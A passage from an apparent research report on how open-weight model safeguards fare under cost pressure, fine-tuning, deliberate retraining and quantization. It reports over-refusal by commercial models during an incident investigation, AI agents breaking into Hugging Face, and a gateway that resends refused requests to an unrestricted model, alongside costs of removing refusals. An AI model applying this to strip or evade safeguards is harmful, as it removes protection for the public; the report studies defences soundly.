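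In an appendix, Tsoy considers firms that can switch to an open-weight model. A firm that stays with the paid provider invests as before but can bargain for a lower fee. A firm that switches starts from baseline safety, and its total becomes the larger of k_m and 1. In the running example, the firm would add 99 points instead of 70 and reach the same total of 100. The total falls only if the paid provider would have exceeded 100 by itself. This is most likely when the provider serves many firms, since one round of training then benefits all of them.

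The implications for real developers are an inference, not a result of the paper. A developer that gives its weights away charges no fee through which deployers could pay for a safer model, so it has no reason in the paper's model to go beyond the baseline. Five deployers would each pay for 99 points, and some of that work would be done five times. Developers do train refusals into models they give away, presumably for reasons outside the paper's model, such as reputation, the law or sales of a hosted version. If a deployer bears hardly any of the harm, its k_m may be below 1. It would then add nothing, and the product would have only the protection that came with the download.

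### What deployers say they use

No published study appears to measure directly which moderation layer deployers of open-weight models choose, which alternatives they reject, or why. The nearest evidence comes from broader surveys. In Cybersecurity Insiders' *2026 AI Risk and Readiness Report*, published on the site of the security company Netskope, 23% of organisations said they enforce AI security at the point of action, where a control can still stop something. Another 31% relied mainly on written policies and employees' compliance, and 11% had nothing. In a 2026 survey by Darktrace, another security company, 34% of organisations said they had put in place prompt filtering or other checks on inputs and outputs to address the risks of generative AI, while 60% had controls on who may use AI tools and 54% had tools that prevent data leaks.

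Filtering appears far from universal in these figures, but both companies sell security products and benefit from alarming numbers. The surveys also mostly cover risks to the organisation, such as an employee pasting confidential files into a chatbot. A firm that reports no filtering on its staff's tools could still run a strict guard on its public chatbot.

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) examined 30 AI agents, systems that take actions as well as answer questions, and found no documented guardrails for nine of them. Consumer agents generally came with guardrails built in, while platforms for building agents left them to the customer. For 25 of the 30, the developer disclosed no internal safety results. A product may have safeguards that aren't documented, but buyers comparing these products have little other information.

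*Measuring Agents in Production* (2025) combined a survey of 306 practitioners with case studies of 20 teams. Seventeen of those teams used proprietary models, and the other three chose open models because of cost or regulation, for example where the volume of work made a closed model too expensive. If this pattern holds generally, deployers who choose open weights watch costs more closely than others do, and they might economise on guards too. Three cases are too few to establish the pattern, and many more companies have adopted open-weight models since.

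People's recommendations are also a poor guide to what they run. *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026) reports on staff who monitor companies' systems for intrusions. To reduce invented answers, nearly all of them favored giving the model documents to draw on, but only one participant reported doing so. Others suggested fine-tuning, which no participant had tried. Participants who recommended running models on their own machines to prevent leaks were using commercial cloud models. These measures are not moderation layers, but the gap suggests that surveys asking firms which safeguards they favor may not show which ones they use. Price or inattention could explain the gap.

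In Uber's account of its choice, Pal and colleagues found that smaller guard models could reject hostile and off-topic requests about as well as larger ones but blocked far more legitimate requests. The team therefore chose one of the larger Qwen models. It used that model to check both requests and answers because a single model was simpler to serve and maintain. Uber did not choose the model with the lowest computing bill, but its reasons still concerned cost in the hypothesis's broad sense. They do not show whether Uber would have paid for more protection than it needed.

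In *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) studied deployers who rent models from hosts, using traffic from the last quarter of 2025 on AI Ping, a service that sends each request to one of many hosts. In their sample, 77.1% of default routing settings favored performance over cost. This is weak evidence that deployers don't focus on cost, because most hosts charged within 5% of the developer's own price for popular models, so there was often little to save. Speed and reliability varied much more than price. Some hosts responded slowly to fewer than 0.3% of requests, while others did so for nearly 5%.

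Price still mattered for some models. On about 1.5 million requests to Qwen3-32B, routing cut the bill by 37.8%, from 7,355 yuan to 4,577. Several members of the team work for AI Ping, which benefits from showing that routing saves money. Li and colleagues say that hosts may add safety layers without changing a model's name, but they did not measure those layers. A deployer that sets its router to prefer speed or price will therefore switch between hosts with different filters, or none, without deciding anything about filtering.

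### What outsiders can detect

Some deployers run models on their own servers, and a few of those servers can be reached from the internet. Ollama, a popular program for running open-weight models, accepts connections only from its own machine by default, but an operator can open it to the internet by changing one setting. SentinelLABS, the research arm of the security company SentinelOne, worked with Censys, which scans the internet, to look for publicly reachable Ollama servers. *Silent Brothers*, which SentinelLABS published in January 2026, reports 175,108 of them in 130 countries over 293 days of scanning.

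At least 201 of the scanned Ollama servers, about 0.1%, had a standard "uncensored" prompt, a standing instruction that removes the model's safeguards. The true number is probably higher, because the scan could read only the prompts that servers exposed. The scan also could not show how many operators used a moderation layer, which would normally run in separate software between the user and Ollama. Anyone who connects directly to the open server bypasses any such layer.

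Many of these operators are probably not deployers. More than a third of the servers appeared only once, and a large share were on home or telecom networks. The steadier servers matter more, since 13% of the servers accounted for nearly 76% of the observations. Operators clearly economised on hardware, since 72% of the model copies whose compression SentinelLABS could identify used only four bits per weight. But carelessness seems a better explanation than thrift for leaving a server open to strangers, because doing so saves little beyond the effort of setting up a login and lets outsiders use the machine at the operator's expense.

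Outsiders can test more of what hosts do. Running a large model is expensive, and customers can't see which version answers them. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) argues that this gives hosts a reason to substitute a smaller or quantized version. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) summarises an audit by Gao and colleagues, who compared text from hosted Llama models with text from Meta's original weights and found that a third of the hosted versions differed.

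The test detects that the answers differ but not why. A host may have quantized the model to save money, fine-tuned it or added a watermark. Ordinary benchmarks are little help to a buyer, because *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) found that quantized models scored about the same as the originals. *One Token Is Enough* offers a cheaper check that needs only one-token answers. When asked to pick something at random, each model favors certain answers, so repeating a few such questions can help identify it. These audits establish that hidden substitution happens, but they do not test whether the substitute refuses fewer harmful requests or check for a moderation layer.

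*Code as a Weapon* (2026) encountered a host's filter by accident while using several models to label prompts that ask for malicious code. A free version of gpt-oss-120b, accessed through OpenRouter, persistently returned errors for 123 prompts. The errors indicated that the host had rejected these prompts before the model received them. Of the 123, 115 came from a well-known set of 520 explicitly harmful requests, so the filter blocked 22% of that set and let the rest through. For the researchers, the rejections were mistakes, because they had submitted the prompts only to have them labelled. Another host could run the same weights with a different filter or none. The case also shows that a free service can include screening, perhaps because a host that charges nothing has more reason to worry about abuse.

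### Who sets the acceptance threshold

In Tsoy's model, a regulator can require a minimum total of safety training. A minimum below k_m changes nothing, because firms already do more. If the minimum is above k_m, firms invest more to meet it, though a very strict minimum can make them abandon the AI model. Tsoy contrasts this with a simpler model by Laufer and colleagues, in which weak regulation can backfire. The same reasoning applies when a private company sets the minimum, if it can tell whether a deployer meets it and can punish one that doesn't.

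Large customers and app stores can both set a standard for safeguards and enforce it. A bank that buys a customer-service bot can write a maximum error rate into the contract, test the bot before paying and cancel if it fails. An app store can remove a product. Apple's review guidelines have long required apps that carry user-generated content to have a method for filtering objectionable material, but they don't specify how much it must catch. Such a requirement gives deployers a reason to have a filter, but no reason to choose a good one over a keyword list.

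Payment firms have used their leverage openly. Civitai is both a hosting platform and a deployer: people share AI models there, many of them for generating images, and can buy a currency called Buzz to generate images on the site. According to Civitai, its payment processors told it in January 2025 to remove all sexual content or lose the ability to take payments. That spring the site banned several kinds of content, including depictions of incest and self-harm, as reported in 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers*. Civitai still lost its card payments. It announced in *Credit Card Payments Pausing May 23, 2025* (2025) that its processor would stop handling them that Friday, and added in an update that the processor had stopped a day early.

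Civitai then banned models designed to recreate real people. 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow* reports that the site cited both pressure from payment processors and new laws in the United States and Europe. Tensor.Art, also under pressure from payment processors, restricted pornographic and celebrity models, according to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms*.

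According to Civitai, the processors demanded that it remove a category of content: "Not 'moderate better.' Not 'reduce.' Remove." Civitai has an interest in describing its own moderation as strong, and 404 Media had repeatedly shown people using the site to make sexual images without consent. But if its account is right, a better filter would not have satisfied the processors. Civitai later offered a version of the site without sexual content for people who wanted to pay by card. A demand like this can make a deployer drop a whole line of business without giving it any reason to improve its screening of what remains.

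Payment firms also can't pressure anyone who doesn't need to take payments. After the ban, users re-uploaded more than 5,000 of the models to Hugging Face, according to 404 Media, cited in *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (2026). Hugging Face's rules already forbade sexual content made without consent, so the weak point was enforcement. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (2025) reports that a May 2026 search of both sites for terms that often accompany abusive image models returned over 29,000 results. The terms included ordinary words such as "realistic" and "girl", so the figure is not a count of abusive models.

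Governments can in turn put pressure on payment firms. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* reports that 47 state attorneys general wrote to Visa, Mastercard, PayPal and others in 2025, asking them to actively look for sellers of sexual deepfakes and to cut off those they knew about. A rule that looks to a deployer like a private company's own may therefore partly reflect what the company expects the law to require.

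### When a filter blocks too much

Customers can also set an upper limit on screening. In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face's systems, and the company later learned that they were OpenAI's. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how its staff used language models to reconstruct the attack from a log of more than 17,000 events. They first tried leading commercial models, but the log was full of real attack commands, and the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Staff then switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, which they ran on the company's own machines. With AI, the analysis took hours instead of the usual days.

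Fortune (2026) reports, from a later Hugging Face account, that the commercial models were Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which "refused a large part of that work". Neither account cites price as a factor. Each wrongly blocked request cost the marketplace a cent in the earlier example, but the loss during a break-in can be enormous, so a strict filter was the expensive option for Hugging Face regardless of its running cost. The company also needed little protection against misuse, since only its own investigators were using the model. By running GLM-5.2 itself, it also avoided sharing stolen credentials with another company.

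Hugging Face wrote that the episode was not an argument against safeguards on hosted models. Andrew Ng, the founder of DeepLearning.AI, argued in *When Guardrails Go Wrong* that open models make cyber defence easier. The case supports a narrower claim, that wrongly blocked work can push a skilled user from a closed model to an open one. Hugging Face had the machines and staff to switch during an emergency, and its business depends on open models. An ordinary retailer might have waited for the provider to lift the block.

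Some security specialists now advise companies to plan for such refusals. Cisco Talos, Cisco's security research group, published an opinion piece that calls the lost time a "safety penalty" and recommends measuring how often a model refuses legitimate work. It suggests, among other things, a gateway that detects a refusal and sends the same request to a smaller, unrestricted model. It also names hosts, including Baseten and Together AI, that will run a customer's model without adding refusals. Cisco Talos wants each company to control its own safeguards, not to run models without any. A security team can probably manage that, but a shoe retailer that rents from the same kind of host would have no moderation layer until it added one.

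## Which safeguards survive fine-tuning

A retailer that rents a model without a moderation layer depends on the refusals the developer trained into the model. Those refusals cost the retailer nothing, but the software company may have weakened them by fine-tuning the model on customer-service data, even though the data were harmless.

Qi, Zeng and colleagues drew attention to this problem in 2023 with *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* They suggested, as one possible cause, that a model forgets part of its safety training as it learns new material. Recent experiments measuring how often refusals weaken provide evidence against this explanation.

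### Accidental loss of refusals

In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026), Cao, Lyu and colleagues fine-tuned eight chat models on ordinary data, producing 138 altered copies. Three of the five data sets (Alpaca, Dolly and Code-Alpaca) pair general instructions with helpful answers. The other two contain school maths problems (GSM8K) and medical exam questions (MedQA). Most copies were made with LoRA, a fine-tuning method that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. Training ran for 200 steps with eight examples per step, or 1,600 examples per copy.

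The team then sent each copy 288 harmful requests and used a separate language model to judge whether the answers gave the help requested. Before fine-tuning, Llama-3.1-8B refused to explain how to rob a bank. The copy trained on Alpaca offered a plan, while the copy given the same amount of training on maths problems still refused.

The table shows the share of harmful requests each model complied with. Each model had 15 LoRA copies, and a copy counts as weakened if its compliance rose by at least ten percentage points.

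| Model | Before fine-tuning | Weakened copies | Other copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.7% | 34.0–59.0% (9 copies) | 0.3–1.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 3.1% | 23.3–33.7% (9) | 1.4–3.8% |
| Ministral-8B | 24.3% | 46.2–91.7% (9) | 21.9–28.1% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 7.3% | 18.1–23.6% (4) | 1.7–15.3% |
| OLMo-2-13B | 1.0% | 11.8–47.6% (10) | 0.3–8.3% |
| Qwen3-14B | 1.4% | 13.2–35.8% (7) | 0.7–11.1% |
| Qwen3-32B | 2.1% | 13.2–21.9% (9) | 0.3–1.0% |
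| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.7% | 11.1–21.9% (9) | 0.3–2.8% |

The effect of fine-tuning on refusals depended heavily on the kind of data. In the first seven models, Alpaca weakened refusals in all 21 copies, Dolly in 18 and Code-Alpaca in 15. The maths and medical questions left refusals almost unchanged, except that maths raised OLMo's compliance by 23 to 35 points. One plausible reason is that every example in an instruction collection shows a request followed by help, while a maths problem looks nothing like a request for a scam message. If so, customer-service conversations belong with the riskier data, because they also show requests followed by help.

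However, a deployer can't rely on the type of data alone. Cao and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B's refusals survived training on these maths problems, but *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that LoRA training on the same problems substantially weakened the model's safety. Different training settings or different ways of measuring safety might explain the conflict.

Chance also affects how well refusals survive fine-tuning. Cao and colleagues trained three copies of each model on each data set, changing only the random seed, which determines things like the order of the examples. Compliance typically differed by 5 points among the copies, and in one case by 26. A software company could repeat a recipe that worked before and still get a model with weaker refusals.

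### Why harmless data weaken refusals

Cao and colleagues tested whether the fine-tuned models still represented the difference between harmful and harmless requests. They used probes, simple classifiers that separate the two kinds of request based on a model's internal numbers. They trained the probes on each original model and applied them unchanged to its fine-tuned copies. They took readings at the last token of the user's request and at the last of the fixed markers that follow it, where the model computes the first token of its answer.

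At the end of the request, the probes classified at least 97.7% of requests correctly in every copy, including the copy of Ministral that complied with 91.7% of harmful requests. Just before the answer, they missed a median of 39% of harmful requests in the weakened copies. The models' activations still differed between harmful and harmless requests, but the difference had shrunk by the point where the answer begins, especially in the copies whose compliance had risen most.

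A probe can show that a model contains some information, but not that the model uses it. The experiment therefore doesn't prove that the shrinking difference caused the weaker refusals. At the same point, fine-tuning also disturbed a probe that judged whether a request was long or short, so some of the change has nothing to do with harm. But the length probe followed the loss of refusals much less closely than the harmfulness probe did.

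PGuard, the add-on that reads the main model's internal numbers, needed separate training for every main model. A similar detector that reads the end of the request might keep working after a deployer fine-tunes the model, which would make it both cheap and durable. This is an inference from the probes, which were less accurate on requests from unfamiliar sources. A finished product would also have to handle disguised requests.

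### What it costs to keep refusals working

LoRA usually costs less than full fine-tuning, which changes all the original weights, because it needs less memory. It also weakened refusals less in Cao and colleagues' tests. On the three instruction data sets, Llama-3.1-8B complied with 34% to 59% of harmful requests after LoRA and 54% to 84% after full fine-tuning. For Qwen3-8B, the ranges were 23% to 34% after LoRA and 41% to 71% after full fine-tuning. A deployer who chooses LoRA to save money also gets the safer method, though both methods weakened refusals on those data sets.

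Shorter training also costs less, but it may not do much to preserve safeguards. When the team checked some of the weakened copies after 25 of the 200 training steps, compliance had already risen by 9 points of its eventual 22-point gain.

*RefusalGuard* presents a training method that tries to preserve the internal patterns that refusals depend on while the model learns its new task. On the maths problems, the method kept much more of the models' safety than ordinary LoRA, and the models solved the problems about as well. The software company would have to adopt an unfamiliar method, but the result suggests that its product wouldn't be much worse.

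The company could also add harmful requests paired with refusals to its own training data. This takes little extra computing, but someone has to choose the examples, and too many refusals could teach the model to refuse customers' harmless requests.

Whatever precautions a company takes, it needs to test the copy that goes into the product, because another training run or later compression may give a different result. The test costs very little, since public collections of harmful requests already exist and judging 288 answers costs about 27 cents at GPT-5.2's price in the earlier comparison. Companies that skip the test therefore seem more likely to be unaware of the problem, or to lack the staff to repair a model that fails, than to be deterred by computing costs.

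Deployers may want to fine-tune guard models too, for instance to add a shop's own rules. Majhi and colleagues tested a fine-tuned Gemma that did much worse on unfamiliar jailbreaks than on familiar ones, so a guard fine-tuned this way may do poorly on material unlike its training data. But Gemma started as a general-purpose model, so the test doesn't show whether fine-tuning an existing guard makes it miss harms it used to catch. Most guard models are language models, so this is worth checking.

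### How weakened refusals change the choice of guard

The earlier marketplace received 10,000 harmful requests a day, of which guard A missed 500 and guard B missed 2,000. Suppose that its main model is Llama-3.1-8B and that the model complies with the missed requests at the rates Cao and colleagues measured, taking the lowest rate for a weakened copy. The number of harmful answers per day would be:

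| | Original model (0.7%) | Weakened copy (34%) |
|---|---|---|
| No guard | 70 | 3,400 |
| Guard B | 14 | 680 |
| Guard A | 3.5 | 170 |

The original model with no guard gives fewer harmful answers than the weakened fine-tuned copy with the stricter guard. This comparison overstates the protection from refusals, because the test used plain requests and real attackers also write jailbreaks. A request that gets past a guard may also be more likely to get past the main model. Even so, a deployer could pay for a good guard and still have less protection than it had before fine-tuning the model.

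If each harmful answer costs the marketplace $5, its average loss per missed request rises from 3.5 cents to $1.70. Guard B is the cheapest choice when the loss is 3.5 cents, but guard A is cheapest when it is $1.70. A marketplace that doesn't know about the change would keep guard B and lose about $2,140 more a day than with guard A. In this case, a deployer that cared only about its own costs would buy more protection if it had run the 27-cent test.

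### Deliberate retraining

Some people fine-tune a model to get harmful output. Casper and colleagues point out that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any safeguard inside the weights, so a developer can only hope to make removing it burdensome. Researchers often measure tamper resistance by the number of training steps or examples a safeguard withstands.

Refusal training is easy to undo. In *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025) tested Llama-3 and Qwen-2.5 models with and without their refusals. The original Llama models typically complied with fewer than 5% of requests for help with biological weapons, while altered versions complied with up to 95%. One of the study's training sets had only 51 examples. Altering the models hardly changed their scores on a test of related biology, which suggests that refusal training had left the knowledge in place and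 only made the models less likely to share it.

In unlearning, the developer trains the model further after ordinary training so that it can no longer use certain information. In one version, circuit breaking, the developer changes the model's internal representations of harmful text until they no longer resemble the originals, while keeping those of harmless text nearly the same. Results have been good immediately after this training, but they have not lasted. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) cites research in which fine-tuning on fewer than 100 examples reversed unlearning.

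Developers can also train a model to resist later tampering. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) examine two such methods in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*. TAR repeatedly simulates harmful fine-tuning during training and adjusts the weights so that the model still refuses afterwards. SEAM ties harmful abilities to useful ones, so that training the model for harm also damages its general performance. Kuo and colleagues found that defences against fine-tuning can fail against simpler attacks that involve no fine-tuning.

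Tamper-resistant training also makes models less useful to honest users. In Kuo and colleagues' tests, the protected models were generally worse at following ordinary instructions. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) left TAR out of its experiments because the method needs a lot of computing power and is delicate to run. The paper adds that, in earlier tests, TAR had made models less fluent and harmed unrelated abilities. A developer that competes on benchmark scores therefore has a reason to avoid such a method, even before any deployer sees the model.

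According to O'Brien and colleagues, fine-tuning could consistently undo existing tamper-resistant methods, including unlearning, within several hundred steps. The harmless training runs in Cao and colleagues' study were about that long. Such safeguards might slow down a casual attacker, but a deployer's normal fine-tuning could also remove them.

### Leaving the knowledge out

O'Brien and colleagues tried to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model from the start. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models on 550 billion tokens each, some using a full collection of text and others using versions filtered to remove biology that could help someone make a weapon.

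The filter first searched every document for 6,178 technical terms, which a Llama model had extracted from scientific papers on the subject. More than 90% of documents contained too few of these terms to be flagged and went straight into the training data. A small classifier then scored the flagged documents, and the filter removed those it scored as dangerous. For some models, the team skipped the classifier during the main part of training and dropped every flagged document, about 8% of the total.

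The team's computing contract for all its training runs cost $476,000. The filter accounted for at most 0.83% of the arithmetic in a training run, but this may understate what a developer would pay. Filtering took 80 GPUs about a day and a half, or 2,900 GPU-hours, which added roughly 18% to the approximately 15,600 GPU-hours of one training run. A developer could reduce that share with better software or by using the filtered text for several models.

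On a multiple-choice test of weapons-related biology, the unfiltered model answered 43% of questions correctly and the filtered models answered 34% to 37%, compared with 25% for guessing. In a harder version that did not show the options together, the unfiltered model scored 36% and the filtered models scored 24% to 27%, no better than guessing. The filtered models' average scores on general tests stayed within two points of the unfiltered model's.

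The researchers tested durability by training the models on scientific papers of the kind the filter had removed. The filtered models resisted 10,000 steps of this training, about 300 million tokens, compared with several hundred steps for earlier methods. Step counts from different studies aren't strictly comparable, since the amount of text per step varies, but the difference is more than tenfold. Harmless fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles also left the filtered models' scores on dangerous biology unchanged, while circuit breaking quickly stopped working.

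Each of these 10,000-step retraining runs took about 17 hours on two GPUs, and O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that a few thousand extra steps would add little to an attacker's costs. They expect good training data to be harder to get than computing time. The collection of papers they used, together with its tests, cost its creators more than $200,000.

Filtering failed when the prompt contained the missing information. The team wrote 1,000 questions based on summaries of biology papers and gave the models the relevant summary with each question. The filtered models did well because they could read the answers in the summaries. Circuit breaking helped because it interfered with the models' use of text in the prompt. Filtering and circuit breaking together gave the broadest protection, but no model withstood fine-tuning combined with a prompt that supplied the facts.

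Many commercial products search the web or a company's documents and add the results to the prompt, so this weakness matters to deployers. O'Brien and colleagues note that a person with the same search tool could find the information without the model. But a model could still make a difficult paper easier to follow, which is one of the main reasons people use such products.

These results come from small models that had no chat training, and from multiple-choice questions about one field of science. They don't show that filtering would work as well in a much larger model, which might learn more from whatever the filter missed. Filtering also doesn't help much with behaviour that needs no special knowledge. The team tested other researchers' models, trained on data with toxic text removed, and found them only slightly harder to retrain for harm than unfiltered models, and easier to mislead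 with prompts that contained examples of harmful answers.

### The stakes rise with model size

Losing refusals matters more when a model has more dangerous knowledge. Dombrowski and colleagues estimate a model's dangerous capability by multiplying its score on the weapons-related biology test by the share of dangerous requests it complies with. They call the difference in this estimate before and after the loss of safeguards the safety gap. In the Llama-3 family, biology scores rose from about 55% for the one-billion-parameter model to about 85% for the 405-billion-parameter model. With refusals intact, most of the models had an estimated capability below 0.05, regardless of size. If the smallest and largest models each complied with 95% of dangerous requests after losing their refusals, their estimates would be 0.52 and 0.81.

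That comparison probably understates the effect of size, because guessing alone earns 25% on the biology test. After correcting for guessing, the smallest model's score was about 40% and the largest model's was about 80%. Real weapons work takes much more than answering multiple-choice questions, so these scores are better for comparing models than for measuring danger. The gap also grew with size in the Qwen-2.5 family.

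A developer that tests only the original model would miss this growth. In 2025, Dombrowski and colleagues found no public sign that Meta, Alibaba or DeepSeek tested their models with the safeguards removed. A deployer would therefore learn little from a developer's safety results about how the model might behave after fine-tuning.

Newer models are even more capable. Anthropic's *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) concluded that Z.ai had released GLM-5.3 "without meaningful safeguards". *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) reports that Anthropic spent about $4,400 on computing to remove most of the model's refusals and estimated that an experienced team would need about $1,200. Anthropic sells competing closed models, so it has a commercial interest in this conclusion. But the lower estimate is close to the cost of a single working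 attack by GLM-5.3 in Epoch AI's tests, which suggests that refusals add little to the cost of serious misuse.

Filtered training data is the most durable of these safeguards, and deployers get it for free. Because it does little against everyday harms such as scam messages, cost pressure mainly affects the moderation layer and the small amount of effort needed to check that the refusals still work.

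| Safeguard | Who pays | What it withstands |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | The developer, once | Often not even harmless fine-tuning, which weakened 84 of 138 copies; very little deliberate retraining |
| Careful fine-tuning | Whoever fine-tunes the model, for each copy | Reduces accidental loss but does not reliably prevent it; gives no known protection against later retraining |
| Unlearning | The developer, once | Fewer than 100 examples can reverse it; circuit breaking also failed under harmless fine-tuning |
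| Tamper-resistant training | The developer, once; users may get a less capable model | Several hundred steps at most in earlier tests |
| Filtering of training data | The developer, once | Harmless fine-tuning, and 10,000 steps or about 300 million tokens of deliberate retraining; fails when the prompt supplies the facts |
| Separate guard model | The deployer or host, with every message | Any fine-tuning of the main model, but whoever runs the software can switch it off |

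## Which safeguards survive repackaging

Suppose the software company tests its fine-tuned customer-service model and finds the refusals intact. Before the retailer can use the model, the company has to quantize the weights, convert them to a file format the host's software can read, and upload the result. It might also merge the model with another. Each of these steps can weaken a safeguard or drop one, even though none of them trains the model on a new task.

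### What travels with the weights

Refusal behaviour is stored in the weights, so every copy has it unless a change to the weights damages it. The other safeguards are in separate text, files or software. A chat template marks each speaker's turn in the format the model saw in training. A system prompt is a standing instruction placed before the conversation, and some templates include a default one. A watermark is a hidden pattern that lets a detector recognise a model's output. The software around the model usually adds the watermark, so it disappears when someone runs the same weights with other software.

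| Change | Refusals | Template and default system prompt | Separate guard model | Watermark trained into the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantization | Often close to the original, but some copies refuse far less | Stay the same if someone copies them | Works as before if someone copies it | May weaken |
| File conversion | Stay nearly the same | Stay the same if the converter handles them correctly | Easily left behind | Should remain |
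| Merging | Depend on the models merged | Usually come from one of the models | Easily left behind | May weaken |
| Distillation | Pass on only if the training text teaches them | The new model needs its own | Easily left behind | May pass on if the training text carries it |
| Re-uploading | Stay the same | The uploader can edit or omit them | Easily left behind | Remains |

A missing or altered chat template can affect refusals too, because the model receives conversations in a format that was rare in its refusal training.

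### How quantization works

Developers often release weights as 16-bit numbers. A 4-bit number can take only sixteen values, so the quantizing program divides the weights into groups, stores a shared scale for each group, and rounds every weight to a multiple of that scale. If the largest weight in a group is 1.40 and the program stores it as 7, the scale is 1.40 / 7 = 0.2. With 8 bits, the program can store that weight as 127, which makes the scale about 0.011.

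| Original weight | After 8-bit rounding | Whole number stored at 4 bits | After 4-bit rounding | 4-bit error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.37 | 0.375 | 2 | 0.40 | +0.03 |
| −0.82 | −0.816 | −4 | −0.80 | +0.02 |
| 0.05 | 0.055 | 0 | 0.00 | −0.05 |
| 1.40 | 1.400 | 7 | 1.40 | 0 |

The model multiplies weights by inputs and adds up the results. If all four inputs are 1, the original weights and the 4-bit weights both give 1.00, because the rounding errors cancel out. If only the third input is −1, the original weights give 0.90 and the 4-bit weights give 1.00. If only the first two inputs are −1, the original weights give 1.90 and the 4-bit weights give 1.80. The same rounding can therefore raise one result, lower another and leave a third unchanged, and whether a model refuses depends on a great many sums like these.

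Quantization saves a lot of money. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes an open-weight model with 501 billion parameters. Its weights take up 934 GiB at 16 bits, 469 GiB at 8 bits and about 274 GiB in a mostly 4-bit version. In one test that held the speed for each user equal, a GPU running the 4-bit version produced six times as much text as one running the 16-bit version. A deployer under cost pressure will almost certainly want the 4-bit version.

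### Refusals before and after quantization

Several formats use about four bits per weight. Q4_K_M is a common setting for GGUF, a file format popular for running models on ordinary computers. AWQ and GPTQ usually use sample text to choose the rounded values. NF4 is an option in Hugging Face's Transformers library.

*Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (Kaya, 2026) compared three small chat models with their quantized copies on 400 jailbreak prompts. *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models* (Abbas, Zia and Windridge, 2026) gave eight models 520 harmful instructions and used human labels to correct the automated scores. *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) compared formats across six models. *Q-resafe* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested two older models. *The Effect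 of Quantization on Clinical Benchmarks* (2026) used harmful medical requests. Reflection tested Beam on its own safety suite.

| Test | Models | Format | Change from the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaya | Llama-3.2-3B | 4-bit, default in Apple's MLX software | Compliance with jailbreaks fell from 45.0% to 34.8% |
| Kaya | Llama-3.2-3B | Q4_K_M | No significant change |
| Abbas and colleagues | Eight, under 2 billion parameters | NF4 | Harmful compliance rose by 2.6 points on average |
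| Kadadekar | Six, up to 7 billion | GGUF, Q4_K_M and higher | Refusals, as labelled by an AI judge, moved by less than 3 points |
| Kadadekar | The same six | AWQ and GPTQ, 4-bit | Refusals, by the same judge, moved by up to 57 points |
| Chen and colleagues | Llama-2-7B | AWQ, 4-bit | Harmful answers rose from 29.8% to 42.4% |
| *The Effect of Quantization on Clinical Benchmarks* | Qwen2.5-7B | 4-bit | Refusals fell from 37.3% to 30.7% |
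| Reflection | Beam, 501 billion | NVFP4, mostly 4-bit | Refusals and redirections went from 88.9% to 88.5% |

A small average change can hide large changes in individual models. Abbas and colleagues found a small average effect, but one model's rate of answering without a refusal rose by 18.5 points. Seven of Kadadekar's eleven AWQ and GPTQ copies lost between 12 and 68 points on a separate, direct measure of refusal, while their answer quality held steady or improved. A company that checked only whether the quantized model still answered well would probably have approved all seven.

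Kaya's experiments suggest why the results vary so much. For two of the models, Kaya made copies with errors the same size as the real rounding errors, but shuffled or random. On average, these copies behaved much like the originals. Reversing the sign of every real error tended to push refusals the other way, and doubling the errors made the effect larger. The particular pattern of rounding errors therefore seems to matter, as in the four-weight example, and the number of bits alone doesn't predict the result. Consistent with this, *Investigating the Impact of Quantization Methods on the Safety and Reliability* (Kharinaev, Moskvoretskii and colleagues, 2025) tested 66 quantized variants and, as Kaya reports, found no method that was consistently safest.

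A lower rate of harmful answers isn't always an improvement, either. The 4-bit copy of Llama-3.2-3B also refused 5.7 percentage points more of the harmless requests phrased like jailbreaks. A deployer loses business from those refusals, as it does from a guard's mistaken blocks.

Some of the disagreement between studies comes from how they count refusals. Abbas and colleagues found that a common keyword detector caught only a third of the refusals in their labelled sample. One model family wrote "can't" with a curly apostrophe, which the detector's list did not include. Even with a corrected detector, measured refusals fell by 4.7 points, well above the 2.6-point rise in harmful compliance. Abbas and colleagues also cite Prasad and Pal, who found that 4-bit quantization barely affected safety in most models and that the setting that controls randomness in word choice mattered more.

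At 8 bits, Kaya found no significant change in any model after correcting for the number of tests. In one test, between 3% and 10% of prompts switched between compliance and refusal, but the switches roughly cancelled out. A deployer should therefore compare rates over a few hundred prompts and not worry about a single changed answer. Using 8 bits doesn't guarantee that safeguards survive, since Chen and colleagues measured a rise from 29.8% to 39.1% in an 8-bit AWQ copy.

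File conversion by itself seems to have little effect. Kaya converted the 16-bit weights of two models to GGUF and ran them in different software, and neither model's behaviour changed significantly.

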